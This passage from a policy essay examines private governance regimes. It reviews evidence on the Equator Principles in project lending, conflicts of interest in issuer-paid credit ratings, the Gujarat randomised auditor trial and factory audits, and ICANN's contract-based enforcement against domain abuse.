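*Banking on the equator* (Scholtens and Dam, 2007) compared early adopters of the principles with other banks. The adopters were significantly larger and had different social, ethical and environmental policies, but were similar in most other ways. Shareholders did not react badly when banks announced that they were adopting the principles. Scholtens and Dam concluded that banks used adoption to signal responsible conduct. Their comparison can't establish whether the principles improved the banks' policies or attracted banks that already had better ones.

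Pressure from campaigners and from other banks helped the principles spread. *Self-regulation in sustainable finance* (Contreras, Bos and Kleimeier, 2019) studied 18,729 pairings of banks that arranged project loans together between 2003 and 2014. Banks under the most pressure from partners that had adopted the principles were 33% more likely to adopt them than banks under the least. A bank with an average market share was about 67% more likely to adopt them if it had been involved in a controversial deal that campaigners had targeted. This effect was weaker for banks with larger market shares, perhaps because they had less need of the reputation that membership brings.

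This pattern complicates any comparison between members and non-members. A non-member must meet the principles' requirements when it arranges a loan jointly with a member, so some of the benefit may appear among non-members. Contreras and colleagues noted that nobody had yet shown whether the principles had advanced sustainable development.

### Loans from four American banks

In *The Economic Consequences of Firms' Commitment to ESG Practices* (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance), Amiram, Gavious and colleagues tested whether adopting the principles changed banks' ordinary corporate lending. Citi adopted the principles in June 2003, Bank of America in April 2004, Wells Fargo in July 2005 and JPMorgan in December 2006. Because these dates differ, the study could use a difference-in-differences comparison. For each adoption, it compared the bank's loans with loans from banks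 that had not yet adopted the principles or never did, so that early adopters were not the comparison for late ones. It matched the loans by the borrower's industry, the borrower's credit rating and the year.

| Outcome | Loans in the sample | Estimated effect of adoption | Sample average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest above the benchmark rate | 17,643 | −0.44 percentage points | 2.13 points |
| Contract has an environmental covenant | 1,340 | +19 percentage points | 61.5% |
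| Length of environmental covenants | 1,340 | +164 words | 256 words |
| Borrower's emissions score, out of 100 | 3,042 | +8 points | 44.5 points |

Borrowers accepted more environmental covenants of every type, including promises to clean up pollution and to hire outside auditors. Amiram and colleagues argue that these covenants lower lenders' risk, and that competition makes lenders pass on part of the saving as cheaper loans.

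Selection probably explains part of the fall in interest rates. Cleaner companies may have moved to banks that had adopted the principles, and they would have been safer borrowers anyway. When Amiram and colleagues controlled for fixed differences between borrowers, the estimated fall shrank from 0.44 to 0.20 percentage points and was significant only at the 10% level. It was 0.35 points when they kept only companies that had borrowed from the same bank before and after adoption, along with matched loans from other banks. They argue that selection is part of how the principles work, because a company can show that it is clean by choosing a strict lender. That may be true, but a company that was already clean gets a cheaper loan without polluting any less. They also report these tests only for interest rates, although selection could equally distort the result for emissions scores.

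Interest rates at the adopting banks may already have been falling relative to those at other banks before adoption. The gap was 0.33 points higher five years before adoption, and 0.16 points higher two years before, than in the year before adoption. None of these earlier differences is statistically significant, and Amiram and colleagues treat the trends as parallel. But the estimates are imprecise, so part of the later fall could be a continuation of the earlier one. Other events at the four banks may also have affected their rates. Bank of America, for example, completed its takeover of another large bank, FleetBoston, two weeks before it adopted the principles.

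Amiram and colleagues also conclude that the banks actively enforced the covenants, because after adoption, loans with environmental covenants became more likely to end early or be renegotiated, relative to the trend at other banks. The estimated effect on early termination is 24 percentage points, but their coefficients imply that most of this came from a change at the comparison banks. At the adopting banks, loans with environmental covenants were about 7 points more likely than other loans to end early before adoption, and 10 points more likely afterwards. At the comparison banks, they went from 8 points more likely to 13 points less likely. The result for renegotiation is stronger, since a little over half of the 39-point effect came from changes at the adopting banks. But companies renegotiate loans for many reasons, and the data do not show how often an environmental breach was the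 cause.

The principles were also not written to govern these loans, which were all made to American companies from 2001 to 2007. They did not formally cover any corporate loans until 2013, and even now they mostly defer to national law in the United States. The study therefore tests whether adoption affected the rest of a bank's business. Such an effect is plausible, since Citi said it had based its wider environmental policy largely on the principles, and the fall in interest was greater at banks with recent experience of project finance. But the study is little help in judging what the principles did for people living near a project such as a dam in Laos.

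*Does it pay to be Green?* (Power and Tandja-M., 2025) uses international data on project loans, which are closer to what the principles cover. It also found that borrowers from adopting banks paid less interest, and that these loans attracted more lenders. But it estimates that loans would not be cheaper for companies that used these banks only because a policy encouraged it. If so, the lower rates depend partly on which companies choose these banks, and a government could not extend the benefit to everyone by making the principles compulsory.

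The evidence that adoption changed loan contracts is fairly good, but the evidence that it reduced harm is much weaker. The emissions score in Amiram and colleagues' study depends partly on a company's stated commitment to cutting emissions, so it could rise without pollution falling.

### Evidence from the projects

Most of the evidence about the projects themselves comes from BankTrack, a campaign group that wants banks to stop financing fossil fuels. *Trust Us, We're Equator Banks* (2020) examines 37 projects that BankTrack selected from high-risk industries, all financed by banks under the principles. BankTrack searched online for signs that each project had consulted local people and had a complaints procedure, and asked the banks about anything it couldn't find.

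Of the 37 projects, 24 were missing at least one of the two (23 according to the paper's own table), and 16 were missing both. Six of the seven mining projects had both, while six of the eight hydropower projects had neither.

A missing web page doesn't prove a breach, because a company may have consulted villagers in person without putting anything online, and Category B projects need a complaints procedure only "as appropriate". For seven projects, banks said that the missing process or data existed but that they couldn't share the evidence. The survey therefore shows that outsiders often can't check whether a project complies, even when they ask the lender, but it doesn't show how many projects broke the rules.

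A follow-up, *Trust Us, We're Equator Banks* (Greep, 2020), examined nine projects in more depth. BankTrack was already campaigning against two of them. In seven of the nine, the developer had not given local people adequate assessment documents. Some communities didn't know a complaints procedure existed, or didn't trust the company that ran it.

One of the nine was the Dakota Access oil pipeline in the United States, which became a focus of protest over indigenous rights. It was a Category A project, but Greep found no complaints procedure for it. After banks financed the pipeline under the principles, BankTrack and indigenous organisations launched a campaign in 2017 that helped bring about the 2020 revision. In certain cases, such as when a project would relocate indigenous peoples, an independent consultant must now check the consultation of those peoples against the IFC's standard.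 This applies even in designated countries. But if it is unclear whether they consented, the bank may still decide that the departure from the standard is justified.

A more recent dispute concerns the East African Crude Oil Pipeline, which is to run through Uganda and Tanzania. BankTrack and two other NGOs concluded in a 2022 assessment that the project did not comply with the principles. The NGOs oppose the pipeline, so their assessment is not neutral, but the regime has no neutral body that could settle the question.

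### Secrecy and complaints

Banks are supposed to report the names of the projects they finance, but only if the client consents, so clients can keep their projects out of the public record. BankTrack's *Tracking the Equator Principles* (2026) describes the resulting reports as patchy. In 2018 the consultancy ERM recommended that banks make consent a condition of the loan, but the revised principles still let clients refuse.

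The association has also declined to create a central body to hear complaints against banks. Its *EPA Response to Feedback During Review of the EPs* (2019) left the idea to a working group and said that outside validation of banks' reports, with penalties, was not under consideration. BankTrack later argued that the United Nations' principles on business and human rights required a central complaints body. In its *Open Response to BankTrack and Colleagues* (2022), the association disputed this and said it was concentrating on complaints procedures at individual projects. These may be quicker and closer to the people affected, but they cover the developer's conduct, not a bank's failure to enforce its covenants.

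Members must now have an independent review at least once every three years and publish a summary. The reviewers check a sample of loans to see whether the bank's procedures meet the requirements. This improves on self-reporting, but it has the same limitation as the later audits of Responsible Care, which checked management systems but not emissions.

More broadly, BankTrack complains that the principles allow too much. It counted at least 200 fossil fuel projects that member banks helped to finance after the Paris climate agreement of 2015, according to Japan Beyond Coal's *[Report] Equator Compliant Climate Destruction (BankTrack)*. The association replies that the principles are a framework for managing risk, and that each bank decides which industries to finance. In its guidance, it advises banks to assume that any project can comply, given enough willingness and time. The 200 projects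 are therefore not evidence that banks broke the rules, but they do suggest that the principles are better suited to changing how a project is built than to preventing it.

### The American banks leave

JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo left the Equator Principles in 2024. Citi, which had drafted the principles, said they would continue to inform its risk management, and other departing banks said they would keep their own environmental standards. The Nordic bank Nordea left in April 2026. By that June, membership had fallen from 138 institutions to 126, according to BankTrack.

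The four American banks were among the most important lenders in the regime, so their loss was greater than a count of members would show. In 2003–2006 they accounted for 86% of the transactions in the loan database that Amiram and colleagues used.

Political pressure is the most likely reason the four American banks left. Republican officials in several states had been accusing banks of boycotting fossil fuel companies, and the same four banks soon left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a climate pact that later closed. Joining the Equator Principles had once protected banks from environmental campaigners, but by 2024 membership could attract political attacks, and there was no formal penalty for leaving.

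The remaining members have also become more careful about acting together. They dissolved the association as a legal entity in 2024. The regime's current website, the Equator Principles Association's *The Equator Principles*, tells banks to decide independently and rules out collective boycotts of a client, industry or project. This protects them against accusations of breaking competition law. But a developer that one bank turns down can try others, including four very large lenders that are now outside the regime.

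Leaving the principles does not cancel the covenants in loans that the banks have already signed, because those are contracts with borrowers. For new loans, each bank can decide how much to require, except when it lends alongside members that still apply the principles. Researchers could compare the four banks' project loans from before and after 2024 to see whether the banks have kept their standards, as they said they would. If the environmental covenants remain as strict and the banks still enforce them, the principles may have created habits that no longer depend on membership.

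## What happens when companies pay those who judge them?

Forest owners pay the auditors who certify their forests, and factories can pay for their own SA8000 audits. Borrowers also pay the agencies that rate their debts, which economists call the issuer-pays model. Credit ratings are a good test of how such payments affect judgements, because ratings are predictions. Researchers can check them against later defaults, but can rarely find out how many violations a factory auditor missed.

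### How a rating became a licence to sell

A bond is a loan that investors can trade, and its issuer is the borrower. S&P's ratings run from AAA, the safest, down to D, for a bond already in default. Bonds rated BBB− or above count as "investment grade", and the rest as "speculative" or "junk".

John Moody published the first public ratings in 1909, for American railroad bonds, and sold them to investors. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) found that investors demanded a higher return on bonds that Moody had rated lower than their market prices implied. No regulation depended on ratings at the time, and Moody relied largely on public information, so investors evidently valued Moody's opinion itself.

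*An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies* (White, 2013) recounts how regulators later made ratings hard to avoid. In 1936 American bank regulators ruled that banks could buy only investment-grade bonds, as graded by "recognized rating manuals". Insurance and pension regulators adopted ratings in the following decades. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, used ratings to set how much capital (owners' money that absorbs losses) securities firms needed. It recognised only ratings from Moody's, S&P and Fitch, and other regulators adopted its list. Without a good rating from one of the three, a bond issuer couldn't sell to many of the largest buyers.

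The agencies began charging issuers instead of investors in the late 1960s and early 1970s. White suggests two likely reasons: photocopiers made it easy for investors to share a rating manual without paying for it, and issuers now needed ratings enough to pay for them. The potential conflict of interest was clear from the start. In 1968 a reporter asked an S&P vice-president whether charging cities and states for ratings might create one, and he said it would not.

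### Did the payer affect the ratings?

S&P started charging companies for bond ratings in July 1974, four years after Moody's. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses this delay for a difference-in-differences comparison of the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P started charging them too, its ratings rose until the gap disappeared.

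S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a category, which cut the issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points. They rose only for bonds where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, which Jiang and colleagues identified by higher expected fees or lower credit quality. If S&P had been too strict before 1974 and was just becoming more accurate, its ratings would have risen for other bonds too.

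Long relationships seem to have a similar effect. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that, among firms with similar measurable traits, those with longer relationships with their rating agency had better ratings but did not default less often. Investors apparently noticed, because they paid less for these firms' bonds than the ratings would suggest.

Going back to charging investors would not necessarily solve the problem. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, a small American agency that charges investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. An insurer that wants a risky, high-yielding bond benefits from a generous rating, which reduces the capital it must hold. When regulations depend on ratings, both the seller and the buyer of a bond may therefore prefer an inflated rating.

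### How AAA mortgage securities failed

A mortgage-backed security is a bond whose payments come from a pool of hundreds or thousands of home loans. Banks divided each pool into slices called tranches. Junior tranches took the first losses, which protected the senior ones, and the agencies rated most of the senior tranches AAA. Banks also bought riskier tranches from many pools and combined them into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). They divided these into tranches too, and the senior ones could also get AAA ratings. Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage-backed securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*.

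A CDO was fragile because the tranches it owned could all fail at once. Suppose a CDO owns one tranche from each of a hundred mortgage pools, and each tranche absorbs its pool's losses between 5% and 10%. If house prices fall in one region, a few of these tranches fail, and the CDO's AAA investors lose nothing. If prices fall across the country and every pool loses 10%, all hundred tranches are worthless, and so is the whole CDO, including its AAA part.

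The agencies, like most lenders, thought a national fall in house prices very unlikely. American house prices rose by about 125% between 1997 and 2006. As long as prices kept rising, a borrower who couldn't make the payments could sell the house at a profit and repay the loan, so even loans to people with poor credit histories looked safe.

The agencies also had much more to lose by refusing a client who arranged mortgage securities than by refusing one who issued corporate bonds. Thousands of companies issue corporate bonds, so losing one of them does an agency little harm. A few investment banks arranged most of the mortgage securities, and any of them could take a lot of work to a competitor. The three largest agencies' annual revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly because of complex securities, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee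 on Investigations.

Banks could exploit this by shopping for ratings. White describes a model by Skreta and Veldkamp in which shopping inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies honestly estimate that 70%, 75% and 80% of a pool deserves a AAA rating, and the correct figure is 75%. If the bank always hires the most optimistic agency, the published ratings will be too high.

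Some agencies also departed from their own models. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs and compared the size of the AAA tranches that a leading agency approved with the size its main model implied. In a draft of the paper, the approved tranches were 12.1% larger on average. The CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades, which should not have happened if the agency had good reasons to override its model.

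It is harder to say how far agencies bent their standards to keep clients and how far banks shopped for the most optimistic agency. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* finds evidence that agencies bent their standards. S&P and Moody's often disagreed about the quality of a CDO's assets and how likely those assets were to default together, yet they typically approved AAA tranches of the same size. AAA tranches rated by both agencies were also more likely to default than those rated by only one, which shopping alone can't explain. But *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) found more downgrades by early 2008 among tranches that only one agency had rated, as we would expect if banks were shopping. Both practices were probably common.

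White reports what had happened by June 2009 to securities issued between 2005 and 2007 with a AAA rating:

| Type of security | Downgraded | Downgraded to speculative |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage-backed securities | 63% | 52% |
| CDOs (rated by S&P) | 90% | 80% |

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission gave a similar figure for Moody's, which eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

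These figures don't show how much of the failure the issuer-pays model caused. White thinks that the agencies would have been too optimistic anyway, because nearly everyone was wrong about house prices, but that pressure from issuers made their ratings worse.

### When reputation is enough

Defenders of the issuer-pays model argue that agencies have to be accurate to stay in business, because issuers have no reason to hire an agency that investors have stopped trusting. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) adds that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, lower-rated ones defaulted more often over ten years, as accurate ratings would predict.

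The ratings may have ranked securities correctly by risk, but regulations relied on the level of risk each rating implied. From 2002, American banks needed capital equal to only 1.6% of the value of their mortgage securities rated AA or better. If those securities were much riskier than their ratings implied, the banks had too little capital, even if lower-rated securities were riskier still.

Concern for their reputation seems to have restrained rating agencies fairly well when they rated ordinary bonds. White finds no noticeable cases of agencies giving in to issuers over corporate, municipal or government bonds in the three decades after they began charging issuers. This is compatible with the small bias that Jiang and colleagues measured, because few investors would have noticed it. The agencies still made serious mistakes, such as rating the energy company Enron investment grade until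 five days before its bankruptcy in 2001.

Ordinary companies publish accounts, and investors can check a rating agency's record on them against decades of defaults. Mortgage securities were harder to understand and had almost no record from a period of falling prices, so an agency could earn large fees for several years before anyone discovered that its ratings were wrong.

More competition among rating agencies may not solve this problem, because it can also make it easier for issuers to shop for a favourable rating. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as Fitch grew into a serious competitor to Moody's and S&P, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting default. But Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings were rising for other reasons. When Bae, Kang and Wang (2015),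 in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, accounted for differences between industries, the link between Fitch's market share and higher ratings disappeared. Results for government bonds are also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* reports that S&P's and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS, a Canadian agency, did. This evidence doesn't establish that competition generally makes ratings worse, but it doesn't justify relying on competition to make them more accurate.

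### Settlements and reforms

The US government sued S&P for fraud in 2013 over its mortgage ratings. S&P settled with the federal government and a group of states in 2015 for $1.375 billion, and Moody's settled similar claims in 2017 for about $864 million. S&P's ratings business made an operating profit of $850 million in 2012, and Moody's made $1.1 billion. The penalties were substantial, but they came about a decade after the ratings and didn't threaten either company's survival.

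*Ratings Reform* (2011) blames the rating agencies' failure on weak competition, near-immunity from lawsuits and the issuer-pays model. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American financial reform after the crisis, required federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules and gave the SEC more power to supervise the agencies. But it did little to change who pays them, Insurance Journal (2011) reported. The Senate had voted for a board that would assign agencies to complex securities, but the final law only required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it.

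White would rather reduce regulators' reliance on ratings than regulate the agencies more heavily. Fazeli's results support this, since they suggest the rules themselves create demand for inflated ratings. But the reform is incomplete, because state insurance regulators still use ratings to set capital requirements.

This matters for private credit, meaning loans that investment funds and insurers make directly to companies. In October 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, warned that the smaller agencies rating many of these loans for American life insurers may have commercial reasons to give generous ratings. Often only the investors see these ratings, so outsiders can't easily compare them with how the loans perform, and an agency's reputation is less likely to suffer if a rating is wrong.

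### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a randomised trial of different ways of paying environmental auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. No government has run such a trial with credit rating agencies.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the state regulator. The scheme had safeguards on paper. For example, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its licence for false reports. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

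The experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. About half, chosen at random, kept the existing system. For the other 233 plants, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of the work.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, without warning the plant or the auditor.
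- In the second year, they paid more accurate auditors a higher fee.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also checked some plants under the existing system, without telling the auditors beforehand. For airborne particles, auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors had reported 73% of the plants as just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the engineers found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

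The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that the main problem was the auditors' incentives rather than a few dishonest firms.

Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and air pollution did not change significantly. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all the improvement, while the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This was because the regulator rarely took severe action against plants slightly over the limit, but often threatened to close or cut off power to those at more than ten times the limit.

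The estimated fall in pollution depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They had good reason to think the extreme readings were real, since those plants had a history of violations. The result for honest reporting doesn't depend on these plants.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. They think the changes depended on each other. For instance, a plant could still bribe an auditor it hadn't chosen if there were no risk of engineers checking the readings. Paying auditors more for accuracy probably helped, since reported pollution at these plants jumped when the higher pay began. Auditors and engineers might have begun to collude if the system had lasted longer.

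A voluntary regime, including one for AI developers, could copy most of this, but its members would have to give up the right to choose their auditors. It would also need a penalty that members fear. Gujarat's regulator could shut down a plant, and without that power, more honest auditing might not have reduced pollution.

### What factory auditors leave out

Clothing brands often pay for audits of their suppliers, but some have the supplier pay. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied this difference in 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries that one large auditing company conducted between 2004 and 2009. They compared different audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories can't explain the results.

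Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid them (about 5.9 instead of 6.5). They also reported 4% fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before. All-female teams reported about 6% more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams about 7% more. Auditors with more training also reported more violations. Surprise visits made little difference, although suppliers had several weeks' notice of announced ones.

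Short and colleagues had no independent count of violations, so they couldn't measure how many the auditors missed. The fall in reported violations might be real if factories improved at about the time they began paying for their own audits, but interviews with the auditing company suggested that brands didn't base the decision about who paid on a factory's record. The study also left out violations of union rights, because auditors in different countries interpreted those rules differently.

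Payment had a much smaller effect here than the whole package had in Gujarat. The two studies measured different things, but one plausible reason is that a brand can pay for an audit without checking its accuracy. A brand could test this by sending a second team, unannounced, to a random fifth of its factories and comparing the reports.

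## How does ICANN, a private body, get companies to obey its rules?

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit founded in California in 1998, cannot make laws, but companies around the world follow its rules because they need its contracts to do business. Unlike a bond issuer, which can look for a more generous rating agency, a company that wants to sell internet names ending in .com or .org has to deal with ICANN.

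### From a name to a contract

Computers find each other by numerical address, so the domain name system translates names such as example.org into these addresses. A computer that doesn't know the address starts with a root server, which holds a copy of a short file called the root zone. This file lists every top-level domain (the last part of a name, such as .org) and the servers responsible for it. The computer then asks the .org servers where to find example.org. If a top-level domain is missing from the root zone, names under it don't work for ordinary users.

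A registry keeps the master database for a top-level domain, as Verisign does for .com. Registrars, such as GoDaddy, sell names to the public and enter them in that database. ICANN decides which generic top-level domains exist and signs a contract with the registry for each one. It also accredits registrars through a standard contract. A company without accreditation can resell names for an accredited registrar, but the registrar stays responsible for them. Country-code domains such as .uk are mostly outside this system. *Submission of Interisle research report* (Rose and Aaron, 2026), a consultancy's study of domain abuse, puts the generic domains at 63% of the total.

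The root zone is a chokepoint, a resource that companies can't do without, so whoever controls it can enforce rules. Anyone may set up a rival root, but hardly any computers would consult it, so its names would be worth very little. A forest owner, by contrast, can sell timber without a label. Some researchers hope that advanced chips could be a similar chokepoint for AI.

When a registrar breaks its contract, ICANN usually begins with private enquiries. It can then publish a notice of breach with a deadline, and finally suspend or terminate the registrar's accreditation. After a termination, it moves the registrar's customers to another company so their websites keep working. This makes the threat of termination more believable, because ICANN can carry it out without punishing those customers.

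### A dispute over a name

Suppose someone registers a domain name one letter away from a bank's and uses it to collect customers' passwords. The bank could sue, but the culprit may live abroad and have given a false identity. The Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy has offered a quicker option since 1999. ICANN makes every registrar include this policy in its contracts with customers, so the culprit accepted it when buying the domain.

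The bank sends a complaint to one of the organisations that ICANN has approved to hear cases. The busiest is the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. The registrar locks the name, and its holder has 20 days to respond. WIPO then appoints a panel of one or three experts. The bank must prove that the name is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith.

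If the bank proves all this, the panel can order the registrar to transfer the name, but it can't award damages. The registrar waits ten business days and then transfers the name unless the holder has gone to court. The registrar could lose its accreditation if it refuses, and the transfer costs it almost nothing.

WIPO handled a record 6,282 cases in 2025, including some about country-code domains, up from 6,168 in 2024, according to Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026). Other organisations issued about 44% of the year's decisions under the policy, and the total number of decisions fell slightly, according to GigaLaw's *Domain Name Disputes Rise and Fall in 2025*.

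Critics say the policy favours trademark owners. The complainant chooses which organisation hears the case, so these organisations have a reason to please trademark owners, much as rating agencies had a reason to please issuers. The law professor Michael Geist reported in 2001 that complainants won about 82% of cases at the two busiest organisations but only 63% at a smaller rival, which soon closed. They also won 83% of cases before a single panellist, whom the organisation picks, and 60% before panels of three, where both sides have some say in who sits on the panel. WIPO, which designed the policy, calls it a vital part of trademark owners' "online brand protection toolkit".

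Trademark owners could win most cases even if panels were unbiased, because they have little reason to pay for a weak case and many cybersquatters never reply. Geist's comparisons are more worrying, but selection could explain some of the gap, since a domain holder with a good defence is more likely to pay for a panel of three. ICANN could test for bias by assigning cases to organisations at random, as the Gujarat experiment did with auditors.

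### The 2024 duties on abuse

The dispute policy helps trademark owners who are willing to pay for a case, but it does little about criminals who buy thousands of cheap domain names and abandon them within days. Under the older contracts, registrars had to investigate reports of abuse but had no clear duty to stop it.

New terms that took effect on 5 April 2024 cover phishing, malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers), pharming (secretly sending people to fake sites), and spam that delivers any of these. When a registrar has actionable evidence that someone is using a domain name for such abuse, it must promptly take reasonable steps to stop or disrupt it. Registries have a similar duty. The contract sets no fixed deadline. ICANN's *Advisory* gives examples of suitable action and requires a company under investigation to show that it complied.

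The companies had asked for these changes, because the more responsible ones wanted ICANN to be able to act against the others. Registries approved the changes with 80% of the vote and registrars with 94%, according to GAC's *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a briefing for the committee through which governments advise ICANN. Once ICANN's board had also approved them, the new terms applied even to the companies that had voted against them.

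In the first six months of the new duties on DNS abuse, ICANN opened 192 investigations, which led to the suspension of more than 2,700 domain names, according to its *Enforcement of Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse Mitigation Requirements* (2025). By early December 2025 it had opened 463 investigations and issued four formal notices of breach under these duties, ICANN staff said in its *Contractual Compliance Update* (2026). Over the first two years, investigations contributed to action against more than 25,000 names, according to *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement*, a summary by the registrar NiceNIC.

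That number is small compared with the amount of abuse. Rose and Aaron found that 8.5 million of the 85 million generic names created in 2025 were on security companies' blocklists by May 2026. But registrars handle most abuse without ICANN's involvement, and the threat of an investigation may affect how they handle it.

### Faster takedowns, but plenty of abuse

The best evidence of an effect comes from the NetBeacon Institute, which is funded by the operator of .org. It had been collecting data since 2022, and before the new duties took effect it set out its plan to test them. eco's *State of the DNS in 2025* (2025) reports that the institute found the share of malicious domain names that somebody dealt with rose from around 85% to more than 90% by late 2024. Much of the rise followed ICANN's first breach notices, in July and September.

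The DNS Research Federation counted only action by registries and registrars, leaving out hosting companies, and got much lower figures. Between September 2024 and May 2025, the share of phishing and malware reports that led to action within 24 hours rose from 13% to 20%. The share that led to action within seven days rose from 20% to about 55%. Most attacks do their damage within a day or two, so many of these takedowns probably came too late to help the victims.

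Neither study shows how much of the improvement the new duties caused. The federation has no data from before April 2024. NetBeacon does, but it had no comparison group, and registrars that had volunteered for stricter rules may have been improving anyway. The European Union's new cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive, also began to apply in October 2024. ICANN's board has acknowledged that its enforcement figures alone can't measure the overall effect. I think the new duties probably sped up takedowns, because the timing fits and ICANN could now punish companies that ignored good evidence.

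The evidence on whether abuse has fallen is discouraging. ICANN sent one of its first breach notices to the registry for .top, a domain it says had been associated with persistent abuse for years. The DNS Research Federation later listed the registry among those whose one-day response had improved most. Yet Rose and Aaron classify 34.6% of the .top names created in 2025, almost 1.8 million, as malicious. Criminals can replace a name as soon as they lose it, so a registry can remove bad names much faster while still selling just as many.

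Rose and Aaron think the true number of malicious registrations across all generic domains in 2025 may be 16.8 million, or 20% of the total. They start with the count of blocklisted names, add names they expect to be listed later, and then add two more for every three listed, a ratio from ICANN's research on names bought in batches. This is a projection, and the ratio may not hold across the market. Karl Auerbach (2026), a former member of ICANN's board, objects even to the starting count, because he considers a blocklist entry hearsay rather than direct evidence. Blocklists contain mistakes but also miss many bad names, so the count could be too high or too low.

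### The American government's role

ICANN got control of the root zone through the American government, not by competing for it. The government had funded much of the early internet, and until 2016 its Department of Commerce authorised every change to the root zone. ICANN processed each request, the department checked that ICANN had followed the procedure, and Verisign edited the file. The department rarely interfered, but it could have given ICANN's contract for this work to somebody else.

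Other governments disliked this arrangement, especially after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 about American surveillance. The following year the department offered to give up its role if the internet community could design a replacement that no government controlled. Its contract with ICANN ended on 1 October 2016.

ICANN's new bylaws replaced this oversight with two main checks. The first is independent review. A person or company that claims ICANN harmed them by breaking its bylaws can take the dispute to outside arbitrators, whose decision is binding. In 2022, for example, a panel ruled partly in favour of the registrar Namecheap, which had challenged how ICANN removed the price caps on .org names.

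The bylaws also created the Empowered Community, five groups representing governments, ordinary users, country-code registries, the bodies that distribute internet addresses, and those with a stake in generic domains. Acting together, they can reject a budget, block changes to the bylaws or dismiss the board, and can enforce these powers in a California court. But dismissing the whole board normally requires four of the five groups to agree, so that power is a safeguard against serious abuse rather than a check on everyday decisions.

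Companies kept obeying ICANN after the American government withdrew, which suggests that a private body can keep control of a chokepoint once everyone depends on it. This doesn't show that a private body could have created the chokepoint without a state's help.

### The sale of .org

The new arrangements faced a test in November 2019, when the Internet Society, a non-profit, announced that it would sell the .org registry to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. More than ten million names ended in .org, many of them belonging to charities. ICANN had removed the price caps on these names only a few months earlier, and charities feared that the new owner would raise prices or give in to pressure to censor them. Ethos offered to limit price increases and to set up a council to protect free expression.

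The registry's contract required ICANN's consent to a change of control. On 30 April 2020 the board refused, citing the change from a non-profit owner to one answerable to investors, and the $360 million of debt the registry would take on. The sale collapsed. No forest certifier or group of banks in the other regimes had that much power over who could own a company.

It's less clear that ICANN's own accountability mechanisms worked. Two weeks before the decision, California's attorney general, who supervises non-profits in the state, urged ICANN to reject the sale and warned that his office would take whatever action was necessary to protect the non-profit community. Charities had also campaigned against it for months. The board might have refused anyway, but this case isn't evidence that a private regime will reject a lucrative deal without oversight from a public official.

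### Coordination and profitable harm

The main objection to treating ICANN as a model is that it mostly solves a coordination problem. Every registrar wants example.org to lead to the same place everywhere, because otherwise nobody would buy the name. Companies gain from a common rule and would lose by breaking it, so they need little policing. A rule that requires them to give up something profitable is harder to enforce.

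The rules on abuse are the best test of whether companies obey ICANN, because registrars make money by selling names to criminals. In January 2025 the number of generic names grew by only 408,000, while 723,000 of the names created that month later appeared on blocklists. *Interisle Study Presented to ICANN Government Advisory Committee* (Piscitello, 2026) quotes Rose telling governments that tolerating abuse can be "commercially rational". The victims, not the registrar, pay for the resulting fraud. Some companies grow without attracting much abuse, so the business doesn't depend on it, but five registrars accounted for half of all the blocklisted names.

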